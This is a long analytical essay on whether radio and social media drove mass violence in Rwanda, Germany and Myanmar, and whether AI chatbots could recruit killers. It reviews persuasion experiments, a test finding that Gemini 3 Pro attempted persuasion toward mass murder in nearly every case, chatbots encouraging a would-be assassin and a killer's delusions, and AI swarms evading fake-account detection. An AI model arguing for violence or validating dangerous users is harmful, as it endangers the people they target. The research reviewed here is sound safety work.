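The organizers of the massacres described so far recruited mostly in person, which required thousands of armed men or a network of local officials. A broadcast reaches far more people at much lower cost. If it could also turn listeners into killers, a small group might need only a transmitter or a social media account instead of that organization. The usual example is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the station that urged Rwanda's Hutu to kill Tutsi in 1994.

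### RTLM and the popular view

RTLM went on air in July 1993, nine months before the genocide. Hutu hardliners close to senior officials founded it, and President Habyarimana was one of its strongest backers. It drew listeners with popular music, gossip and phone-in shows, and soon became the country's most popular station. People also trusted its news more than that of the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported on the crisis.

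After the hardliners took over the government, RTLM was in effect their official station. Its announcers called Tutsi "cockroaches" and presented killing them as self-defence. They sometimes named people and said where to find them, or read out the licence plates of those trying to flee. Yanagizawa-Drott points out that listeners also learned that the government would not protect Tutsi or punish anyone who killed them or took their property, and that Hutu who refused to join in risked being taken for accomplices of the enemy.

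Many writers on the Rwandan genocide think the radio station RTLM caused much of it. Straus collects examples in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. Dallaire, the UN commander, described radio in Rwanda as "akin to the voice of God", and the writer Samantha Power claimed that killers often carried a machete in one hand and a radio in the other. RTLM's most common nickname is "radio machete". In 2003 an international court found two of its founders guilty of inciting genocide.

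Straus finds two claims in this literature. The first is that the broadcasts filled listeners with hatred and fear of Tutsi, which would be persuasion. The second is that Rwandans heard radio as the voice of authority and obeyed it, which is closer to coordination. An article in The Nation mocks the second claim for treating the audience as "automatons".

### Villages with and without a signal

To test whether the broadcasts worked, Yanagizawa-Drott uses Rwanda's hills, which can block an FM signal to one village and leave the next within range. This avoids two problems with comparing listeners to everyone else. People who already hated Tutsi may have been more likely to tune in, and the founders may have put their transmitters where they expected a sympathetic audience.

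RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, and a 100-watt one in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used radio engineers' software to predict the signal in squares of 90 by 90 metres and calculate how much of each village could receive it. He then compared villages within the same commune, adjusting for distance from the transmitter, altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception come mostly from whether a hilltop happened to block the signal. He measured violence by prosecutions in the gacaca courts, and his data cover 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages.

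In simplified form, he estimates:

log(prosecutions) = β × share of the village with reception + adjustments

β comes out at about 0.5, which means that full reception went with 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than no reception. Since few villages were at either extreme, the more useful figure is the effect of one standard deviation of coverage, which went with 12 to 13 per cent more participation.

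Several checks support this result. Radio Rwanda's signal had no detectable effect on violence, so radio reception alone does not explain the result. A household survey from 1999–2000, which did not rely on the courts, found that mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, especially sons, but only if the mothers had lived there during the genocide. These checks make it likely that RTLM's broadcasts increased the violence, but they don't separate the effect of its hate speech from the effect of its news about who was in charge.

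The signal also affected people outside its range, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls a spillover. Militia participation in a village was 47.6 per cent higher when the share of people within 10 kilometres who had reception was one standard deviation higher. Coverage further away made no difference, and participation by ordinary civilians did not rise with reception in nearby villages. Each additional person with reception in a nearby village had about a fifth of the effect of one in the village itself, but about 20 times as many people lived nearby.

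He then estimated how many prosecutions there would have been without the station:

| Type of participation | All cases | Share attributed to RTLM | Cases attributed to RTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, through reception in the village | 77,000 (all militia cases) | 7.7% | 6,000 |
| Militia, through spillovers | as above | 22.3% | 16,000 |
| Civilian | 433,000 | 6.5% | about 28,000 |
| Total | 510,000 | 9.9% | about 51,000 |

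The figures are rounded, so the rows don't add up exactly. The station had a much larger proportional effect on the militias (about 29 per cent) than on civilians. But more than half of the 51,000 were civilians, because the courts heard many more civilian cases.

Both parts of the estimate are fairly uncertain. The civilian effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which means that chance alone would produce such a result up to one time in ten. The 95 per cent interval for spillovers extends down to about a quarter of the central estimate. The courts also heard more cases than there were killers. If RTLM accounts for the same tenth of the roughly 230,000 people the courts convicted of violence, it recruited about 23,000.

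Yanagizawa-Drott also attributes about 50,000 deaths to RTLM, but calls the figure speculative because it assumes that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions. It could easily be too low if militiamen killed far more people each than civilians did. Suppose the militias did 75 per cent of the killing, as the hard core did in Straus's illustration. RTLM would then account for 29 per cent of the militias' killings and 6.5 per cent of the rest, or about 23 per cent of all deaths. That is probably too high, since soldiers and the most zealous killers would have killed without encouragement from the radio.

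### The timing of the killing and the killers' own accounts

Straus had reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2007. The genocide happened across the country, but RTLM's signal did not reach all of it. United Nations figures suggest that fewer than one Rwandan in ten owned a radio, though the 1991 census found radios in 34 per cent of households and people often listened together.

Straus also looked at when the violence began. If RTLM had set it off, places within range should have turned violent first. He had starting dates for about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes. Because he did not know the station's exact range, he tried four possibilities: the whole country, the area around Kigali, the areas a radio technician had described in court, and Kigali plus the flatter, lower regions. None matched the dates well.

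This test depends heavily on where the signal reached. The technician said the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali, but the government agency that supplied Yanagizawa-Drott's data put it at 1,000 watts. If the agency is right, RTLM covered much more of the north-west than Straus assumed, and violence started early there. But the north-west was also the hardliners' political base, so the killing might have started early even without radio.

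The most extreme broadcasts seem to have come too late to explain most of the killing. Most victims died in April, while most of the broadcasts cited by the international court date from 13 May or later. Straus also counted inflammatory words in 34 transcripts, covering about 2,070 minutes of airtime. He found some calls to violence in the first month but many more afterwards, when the government was losing the war. However, only four of the transcripts definitely come from that first month, so a few lost tapes could change this result. A later study, *African Media Portrayals of the 1994 Genocide Against the Tutsi*, uses 21 transcripts from the same month and finds that RTLM's account of the violence resembled that of newspapers in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, which mostly described a civil war and an ethnic conflict. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying “Radio Machete”*, warn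 that research on the broadcasts tends to use whichever transcripts are convenient and to rely on translations.

RTLM's announcers did direct some attacks. The court's judgment describes about ten cases, mostly around Kigali, in which attackers went after a person or place that the station had just named. Straus notes that even 20 times as many would be a tiny part of a genocide with at least 500,000 victims.

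His strongest evidence comes from the 210 convicted killers he interviewed. When he asked whether the radio had led them to take part, about 85 per cent of the 176 who answered said no. None named the radio as their most important reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face, at home, in a bar, at a market or at a meeting.

Few prisoners blamed the radio, even though doing so could have made them seem less guilty, which suggests that it had little direct influence on most of them. But people often misjudge what influenced them, and radio could also have influenced them indirectly. A man could truthfully say that a recruiter had brought him in, even if that recruiter had spent the morning listening to RTLM.

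The 15 per cent who said yes tended to be younger, reported committing more violence, and were more likely to have led attacks. Straus cautiously suggests that the radio may have emboldened a few local leaders. He does not claim that it caused these differences, since the most violent men may have been drawn to the most violent station.

### Does reception measure listening?

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM, which may differ a lot from where they listened. In the median village, only 10 per cent of the area had a signal. But people in rural Africa often carry a radio to the fields or gather where reception is good, and Rwandans farmed on hillsides, where the signal was better than in the valleys. One militiaman used to spend his mornings listening to the radio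 on the roof of his shop, then climb down and tell everyone what he had heard, so the message reached neighbours whom the map would show with a poor signal.

Danning's criticism of the measure is fair, but it weakens the study less than he suggests. If reception is only a rough guide to listening and the errors are random, the study will usually underestimate the effect of the broadcasts. The errors could create a false effect only if they were linked to violence in some other way. Danning suggests that local terrain may have biased the results by influencing both the predicted signal and whether people lived in valleys or on hillsides, but he doesn't show that it did. Some evidence from neighbouring Tanzania also supports using reception as a guide to listening. *The Effects of Independent Local Radio on Tanzanian Public Opinion* (Green, Groves and Manda, 2023) finds that people in villages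 with a signal listened more, although their attitudes changed little.

In his second test, Danning repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict violence in the rest. Given two villages, the model correctly picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 per cent without it. The radio data therefore did not improve its predictions.

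This result doesn't rule out a modest effect, which would hardly show up in such a test because villages differed enormously in how many people the courts prosecuted. For example, if the logarithm of prosecutions had a standard deviation of 1 after the model's other adjustments, a factor that shifted it by 0.12 would explain 0.12², or about 1.4 per cent, of the remaining variation. That is far too little to improve the ranking noticeably. The test does count against the popular view that radio was the main reason some places were more violent than others, which Yanagizawa-Drott never claimed.

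The other studies in Danning's review have mixed results. Hollie Nyseth Brehm used the same radio data at the commune level and found no significant link between radio coverage and the amount of killing. She had earlier found that violence began sooner in communes with better RTLM coverage, which conflicts with Straus's timing test.

Danning wrote his article while working for FIRE, an American free-speech organization. In a summary for FIRE's website, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, he accepts that some broadcasts helped killers find their victims, but he disputes that hateful words led people to kill who would otherwise have stayed at home.

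### Radio for the recruiters

The findings on Rwanda differ less than the studies' titles suggest. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes a tenth of participation to the station, and about 15 per cent of the men who answered Straus's question said the radio had led them to attack. The two figures measure different things, because some of those men would have joined anyway and other people joined through someone who had listened. But by either figure, at least 85 per cent of participation had other causes. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a 2011 blog post, argued that the two studies might be compatible. Straus thinks the broadcasts mattered only in a wider setting of violence, and a comparison of villages within that setting can't disprove this.

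The studies also largely agree about how RTLM worked. Straus's prisoners described a core of local notables and young toughs who went through the community gathering men. Many who denied that radio had influenced them said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. Yanagizawa-Drott cites interviews in which killers recalled militiamen arriving by car from the surrounding area and pushing everyone harder. That would explain why radio reception in one village increased militia violence in neighboring villages. It is also consistent with Rogall's finding that radio could not replace the presence of militiamen. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), in which Straus restates his argument, again concludes that RTLM emboldened hardliners and reinforced in-person recruitment.

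The roughly 28,000 civilian cases fit this account less well, since Yanagizawa-Drott attributes them to radio reception in the civilians' own villages. Some of those civilians may have heard a broadcast and gone out to kill, while others may have followed a local leader who had heard it. He cannot distinguish the two groups with his data.

Full radio coverage had about half as much effect where the share of Hutu household heads with primary schooling was one standard deviation (six percentage points) higher. This may be because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. Militia violence barely increased at low levels of coverage but jumped once most of a village had a signal. The intervals around these estimates are wide, but a jump would be expected if listeners were influenced by knowing that their neighbours were hearing the same thing, as in the earlier account of common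 knowledge.

RTLM's promise that nobody would punish the killers was credible because the station's backers had just taken over the government and the army. A small group with a pirate station could have spread the same hatred, but its listeners would have had good reason to expect the police to arrest them if they killed.

### Nazi radio and Facebook in Myanmar

Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) used radio signal strength to study how radio affected support for the Nazis in Germany before and after they took power. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government kept political news on the radio favourable to itself, and Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the broadcasts, and within weeks radio was increasing their support instead.

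Adena and colleagues tested whether Nazi radio encouraged hostile acts by looking at how often ordinary people denounced Jews to the authorities or wrote antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The study did not measure killing. Denunciations and letters were both more common where radio reception was better, but only in places with a history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the propaganda backfired. By then the state was already persecuting Jews and welcomed denunciations, so an individual needed only to write a letter.

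In Myanmar, too, the state was behind the violence. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began a campaign in Rakhine State against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Mission found that soldiers had led the killing, sometimes with help from local civilians, and recommended that prosecutors investigate senior generals for genocide.

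For most internet users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. Nationalist monks, politicians and army officers used it to portray the Rohingya as invaders, and the company had far too few moderators who could read Burmese. The Mission's chairman said that social media had played a "determining role". The Mission's full report was more careful, describing Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and calling for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. In 2018 the consultancy BSR, commissioned by Facebook (now Meta), reported that some users had exploited the platform to incite violence. The company agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this.

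Both investigations relied on interviews, documents and examples of posts. Neither compared places with more and less access to Facebook, as Yanagizawa-Drott did with radio, so they don't show how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. The army had the troops to drive out the Rohingya and a long history of persecuting them, so Facebook probably mattered more for winning public approval, and perhaps for getting some civilians to help, than for raising a force.

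The case for a direct effect is stronger for the July 2014 riots in Mandalay, which killed two people and followed a false claim on Facebook that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman.

### Where the state opposed the violence

Radio can also draw fighters away from an armed group. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel force that began in Uganda and later moved through neighbouring countries, kidnapped many of its fighters as children. Governments and aid organizations broadcast messages encouraging them to come home, often with the voices of relatives and former rebels. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand and co-authors) measures the effect by using differences in reception caused by hills and changes in coverage over time. The messages led more fighters to defect, and deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces fell. Looting increased because the shrinking group still had to feed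 itself.

This is perhaps the clearest evidence that a broadcast can change what armed people do without a recruiter beside them. But many of these fighters had never wanted to be there, and the messages offered them a way out. Persuading a kidnapped man to go home is surely easier than persuading a farmer to kill his neighbours.

Mobile phones offer a partial test of the effect of coordination, since a phone network has no message of its own. In the studies Danning reviews, better coverage was associated with more violent collective action in Africa, but with fewer attacks on government and coalition forces in Iraq and less violent conflict in Myanmar. Phones help attackers organize, but they also help frightened people warn one another or call the army. The net effect may depend on which side has more people willing to use them.

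Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees in Germany, where the government opposed the violence. They counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, and compared them week by week with more than 3,000 anti-refugee incidents in 2015–17. When there were more such posts, attacks increased more in towns with heavy Facebook use than in similar towns with less. The difference shrank or disappeared when Facebook or the local internet went down, which is hard to explain if the news had simply angered everyone at once.

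The study suggests that social media can set off violence even where the state forbids it. But very few people died in the incidents, which ranged from vandalism of refugee homes to arson and assault. The attackers mostly acted alone or in small groups, and the police were looking for them afterwards.

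## What AI persuasion has been shown to do

A radio announcer gives every listener the same words and cannot answer their doubts. Chatbots built on large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) can argue with each person individually and respond to what they say. If chatbots were far more persuasive than broadcasts, a small group might be able to recruit killers without the militiamen and officials who did most of the recruiting in Rwanda.

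The evidence is easy to misread unless one separates four outcomes:

- a stated attitude, such as the answer to a survey question
- a cheap action, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus
- a costly action, which puts a person's savings, job, freedom or safety at risk
- violence against other people

Researchers have measured AI's effect on attitudes many times, and its effect on easy actions in a few large studies. None of the experiments described here measured violence or actions that require serious effort, risk or sacrifice.

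### Arguing with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports what are probably the largest experiments on attitudes. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through a survey website and used 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, they moved about 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

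The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. A model told to give facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added less than one point, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by exploiting personal data. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, although telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

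Small, inexpensive AI models can be persuasive. When the researchers used a second model to choose the most promising of several possible replies, the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore run a fairly persuasive chatbot without going through an AI company.

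*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with unusually persuasive people, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

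| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits on, the AI only tied with the coached debaters.

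All of these were typed conversations between strangers. An AI that is more persuasive in text than a debating champion may still be a much weaker recruiter than a neighbour who comes to the door with a machete.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A recruiter who relied on one conversation would have to act soon after it. Further conversations might sustain the effect, but this was not tested in these experiments.

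Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found chatbots only about as persuasive as a video of a human speaker or a real campaign advertisement. They used older models and instructed the chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport. In the other 2025 experiments, a similar approach known as deep canvassing worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, so the instructions may explain most of the disagreement. Still, Hackenburg led both of the studies with the largest effects, and a separate team needs to repeat the comparison with experts.

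### Petitions and donations

People's survey answers often don't match what they do. To measure behaviour, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. A conversation with an AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with one on a neutral topic.

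The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructions to provide facts worked best on attitudes but had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies in the second experiment (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies). The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. An AI that is two points better at changing minds is therefore not necessarily better at getting people to act.

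They also found that the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who already did. This is perhaps the most worrying result for mass killing, because organizers of a massacre can start with people who already hate or fear the victims, and need them to act. But signing a petition one agrees with involves almost no effort or risk.

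In their last comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The experts were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Conversations with the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and those with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than people who had never heard a pitch.

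*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the setting. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to the model or read one-sided information cards about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The model outperformed the cards most clearly on investments, where it changed people's choices and what they did with a small bonus. On public policy, it changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations. On supplements, it changed only stated preferences, and in one comparison it did worse than the cards.

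In some conversations, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. It did so in 30 per cent of its replies, compared with 9 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal. The extra manipulation mostly made no difference to the outcome. In the conversations about policy, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and maligning other groups with more. The last result is weak evidence that hate propaganda works, because it is a correlation and the researchers did not correct it for the number of tactics and outcomes they compared.

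### Violence cannot be tested directly

Participants in these experiments gave up a few pounds at most. Nobody had to risk arrest, leave home for weeks or lose friends. In principle, researchers could study some choices that involve such sacrifices, for instance by following people deciding whether to join a strike.

Researchers cannot do the same for violence. An experiment would have to try to make people violent and then see whether they attacked anyone, so every positive result would mean a real attack. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used fictional supplements and small bonuses.

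Researchers can ask people whether they approve of violence, though this measures attitudes rather than behavior. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, did so after the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 1,042 people who believed conspiracy theories about the killing and randomly assigned them to talk to a chatbot that argued against the theories, read a list of known facts, or chat with an AI about something unrelated. On a 100-point scale, belief in the theories fell about 7.5 points more among people who talked to the chatbot that argued against them than among those who had the unrelated chat, but support for political violence did not change. That support was already very low, so it had little room to fall, and the chatbot was not arguing about violence.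 The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot with the opposite aim could raise support for violence.

### Why percentage points are not recruits

If a chatbot moves people 10 points on a policy question, that doesn't show it could recruit 10 per cent of its audience, or a million people out of ten million. There are several errors in that calculation.

An average shift of 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100 can happen without anyone changing sides. If everybody moved from 30 to 40, for example, still nobody would agree with the statement. In the comparison with experts, 48 per cent of those who began opposed to a policy did support it after talking to the AI. But most people hold their views on murder much more firmly than their views on policy.

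Participants in the experiments had also agreed to take part for money. Chen and colleagues looked for an audience outside a survey by advertising a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company. They offered people $1 to talk to it, but of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73 (about 0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertisements. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot would be as effective in real life as in the experiment, but that the videos would keep only 1 per cent of their effect. The median expert they surveyed expected the videos to keep 14 per cent, which would lower the videos' cost to about $7 per voter.

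Very few people are close to committing violence, and equally strong persuasion shifts a rare view by far fewer percentage points than a common one. Suppose a conversation multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. If half the audience agreed beforehand, 60 per cent will agree afterwards, a gain of 10 points. If only 0.1 per cent agreed beforehand, the share rises to 0.15 per cent, a gain of 0.05 points. Real persuasion may not follow this rule, but it is a more reasonable starting assumption than a 10-point gain on every subject.

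Agreement is also a long way from action. In the time between them, a possible recruit hears other messages from family, friends, clergy and the news, and may think about prison. The following table puts these steps together for a group that wants people to take part in an attack:

| Step | Input | Basis for the input | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an advertisement for the chatbot | 10 million | Invented | 10,000,000 |
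| Talk to it | 0.9% | Chen and colleagues' $1 offer | 90,000 |
| Become willing to take part because of the conversation | 0.05% | Invented, using the odds above | 45 |
| Are still willing months later | 14% | Share of the AI's effect on policy attitudes that lasted | 6 |
| Act despite rival messages and the police | 10% | Invented | 0.6 |

The result is less than one recruit, where the simple multiplication gave a million. The invented inputs could be very wrong. If 5 per cent of the audience were willing to take part before they talked to the chatbot, the same odds would add 2.3 points and the table would end with about 29 people. If all ten million also talked to the chatbot, it would end with about 3,200. That many extra people ready to kill would be a grave terrorist threat, but they would be far fewer than the 50,000 or so soldiers and militiamen who went from village to village in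 Rwanda, and they would be strangers to one another.

### How much better could it get?

The table covers a single conversation and may understate the danger for several reasons. People who choose to talk to an extremist chatbot will be more receptive than average, and they could talk to it every day. Each conversation in Chen and colleagues' study cost about five cents in computing, far less than a human recruiter's time. The models are also improving. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size.

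The shortage of willing listeners also matters less to anyone who controls a chatbot that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. But only a large company, or a government that can give orders to one, has that kind of access, so this argument applies more to states than to small groups.

Those who doubt that AI persuasion leads to killing can point out that every measured success involved a view or an act that was legal, respectable and nearly free. The largest effects were on policy questions that most people had not thought about much. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or people might get bored and stop replying. Persuading someone to attack a neighbour would take an enormous improvement over persuading them to donate 21 pence, and a gain of a few more points on policy questions would be weak evidence of progress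 towards that.

The experiments are good evidence that AI can already persuade as well as skilled people, at least in writing. They are much weaker evidence that a chatbot would turn large numbers of peaceful people into killers. The more plausible danger is that it would push some people who already sympathize with violence a little further, as the petition experiments found for much milder causes.

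### Models that will argue for violence

Researchers can test whether a model will argue for violence more easily than whether anyone would believe the argument. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) introduced a test that measures attempts at persuasion. The researchers tell one model to persuade a user of some statement, have a second model play the user, and use a third to judge whether the first one tried, so no human risks being persuaded. Many models that always refused direct requests for help with a crime were willing to try to persuade somebody else to commit it.

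*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), an update from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, tested whether three newer models would attempt persuasion on subjects that included mass murder, torture and other serious crimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did in nearly every case, up from 35 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90 per cent to about 25 per cent when the researchers set it to reason for longer before answering. The same setting made no difference to the other two models, whose rates were already close to zero.

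These results show that companies can train a model to refuse almost all such requests without making it useless for other purposes. But a company's next model may score worse than its last, so scores from February 2026 are a poor guide to models released since then. Refusals by the leading companies' models also do not stop someone running their own copy of a small, freely available model.

The users in this test were simulated, so it doesn't show whether a willing model would persuade real people. Kowal and colleagues accept that nobody can ethically measure that. They argue that even a low success rate could cause serious harm, because AI has proved persuasive on subjects as different as vaccination and voting. That is a good reason for companies to prevent such persuasion, but the evidence from vaccination and voting doesn't make the success rate any easier to estimate, because most people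 already consider both acceptable.

### Violent users

The only direct evidence about violence comes from individual cases. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it encouraged him when he talked about his plan. In October 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. But the judge found that he had been thinking about killing before he became psychotic, and he had earlier applied for military and police jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family.

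In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in Connecticut. He had spent months telling ChatGPT that he believed people were plotting against him, and had posted videos of conversations in which it took his suspicions seriously. His mother's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had strengthened his delusions and directed them at her.

Cases like these show that a chatbot can encourage a dangerous person where a friend might have argued with him or called for help, but not how often this happens or whether he would have attacked anyway. Any product with enough users will have some killers among them, even if it has no effect on their behavior. If 500 million people used chatbots and 5 in every 100,000 of them killed somebody each year, which is close to the world's murder rate, 25,000 users a year would be killers. Investigators would find troubling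 conversations on some of their phones. To find out whether chatbots made a difference, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who did not use them. They would also have to count the cases in which a chatbot talked somebody out of an attack, though these rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

Both men were isolated and severely disturbed, and each had one particular victim in mind. Chail's chatbot produced approving replies, but he still went to Windsor alone. Most of the policemen at Józefów and the farmers in Rwanda were neither isolated nor severely disturbed. They went along with people they knew, under leaders who told them where to go.

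## How AI could change the organizing of people for violence

Besides recruits, the earlier killings required leaders willing to kill, an armed core, impunity, a way to find and hold the victims, and usually a war or upheaval. AI could make some of these easier to get and leave others as hard as before. How much that helps depends on what an actor already has. A small group without a state starts with almost none of these things, while a government may start with nearly all of them. An AI system that tried to direct people itself would start with the least, because it could not do even simple physical tasks such as standing at a roadblock.

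### A small group trying to mobilize strangers

AI could most obviously help a small group by running its propaganda. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a "malicious AI swarm", a set of AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) that keep lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. They adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. One operator could run thousands of personas this way, whereas a conventional troll farm needs staff to write its posts.

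Many seemingly independent accounts can make an opinion look far more common than it is. Schroeder and colleagues expect this to matter because people form opinions partly from what their peers think. It could also matter in Granovetter's threshold model, since someone waiting for enough others to take part might count fake accounts among them.

The deception is harder to keep up when people have to meet. In the earlier example of a village, each person joins only if they expect 50 others to. If a fake online crowd convinces 20 of them, those 20 turn up, find only one another and go home. The fake crowd would have to fool more than half the village at the same time, and those villagers would also have to believe, as RTLM's listeners could, that nobody would punish them.

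There is little evidence that online influence operations change what people do. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, used fake Twitter accounts to influence the US election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that constrain human-run operations, though they call the harms they describe conditional. They also suggest that AI swarms may "tip norms into action", citing an experiment by Damon Centola and his co-authors (2018) in which a committed minority of about a quarter could change a group's convention for naming a face in a photograph. That is weak evidence that swarms could lead people to join an attack.

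*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a more cautious follow-up on Africa by some of the same researchers, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The researchers expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, because an effective campaign still depends on local networks. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and radio was still the most widely used source of news in a recent survey of 38 African countries. A rumour that starts online can reach people who are offline through talk radio, religious leaders and word of mouth, much as RTLM's broadcasts reached some Rwandans through militiamen who listened to them.

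Language models work less well in many African languages than in English. This makes it harder to automate a convincing campaign, but also harder for automated moderation to recognize incitement.

Platforms usually detect fake accounts by looking for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI can vary the style and timing of posts enough to evade these checks. This does not hide the real people who answer the fake accounts. In 2020 the FBI arrested men who were plotting to kidnap Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan. Their group had not stayed secret for long. An army veteran who found it on Facebook went to the police when he heard members talk about killing officers, and then informed on them for months. Defence lawyers accused the FBI of steering the plot, and juries acquitted some of the men.

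The risk of exposure grows with the number of recruits. If each recruit independently has a 1 per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one of n recruits does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 40 per cent for 50 recruits and over 99 per cent for 500. The 1 per cent figure is only illustrative. Recruits who are close friends may be more loyal, but a group that mobilizes strangers lacks that loyalty.

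A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. When an informant warned about the Rwandan militias in January 1994, UN headquarters refused to let Dallaire seize their weapons. AI propaganda would be more dangerous in a place like Punjab in 1947, where armed groups already acted with impunity.

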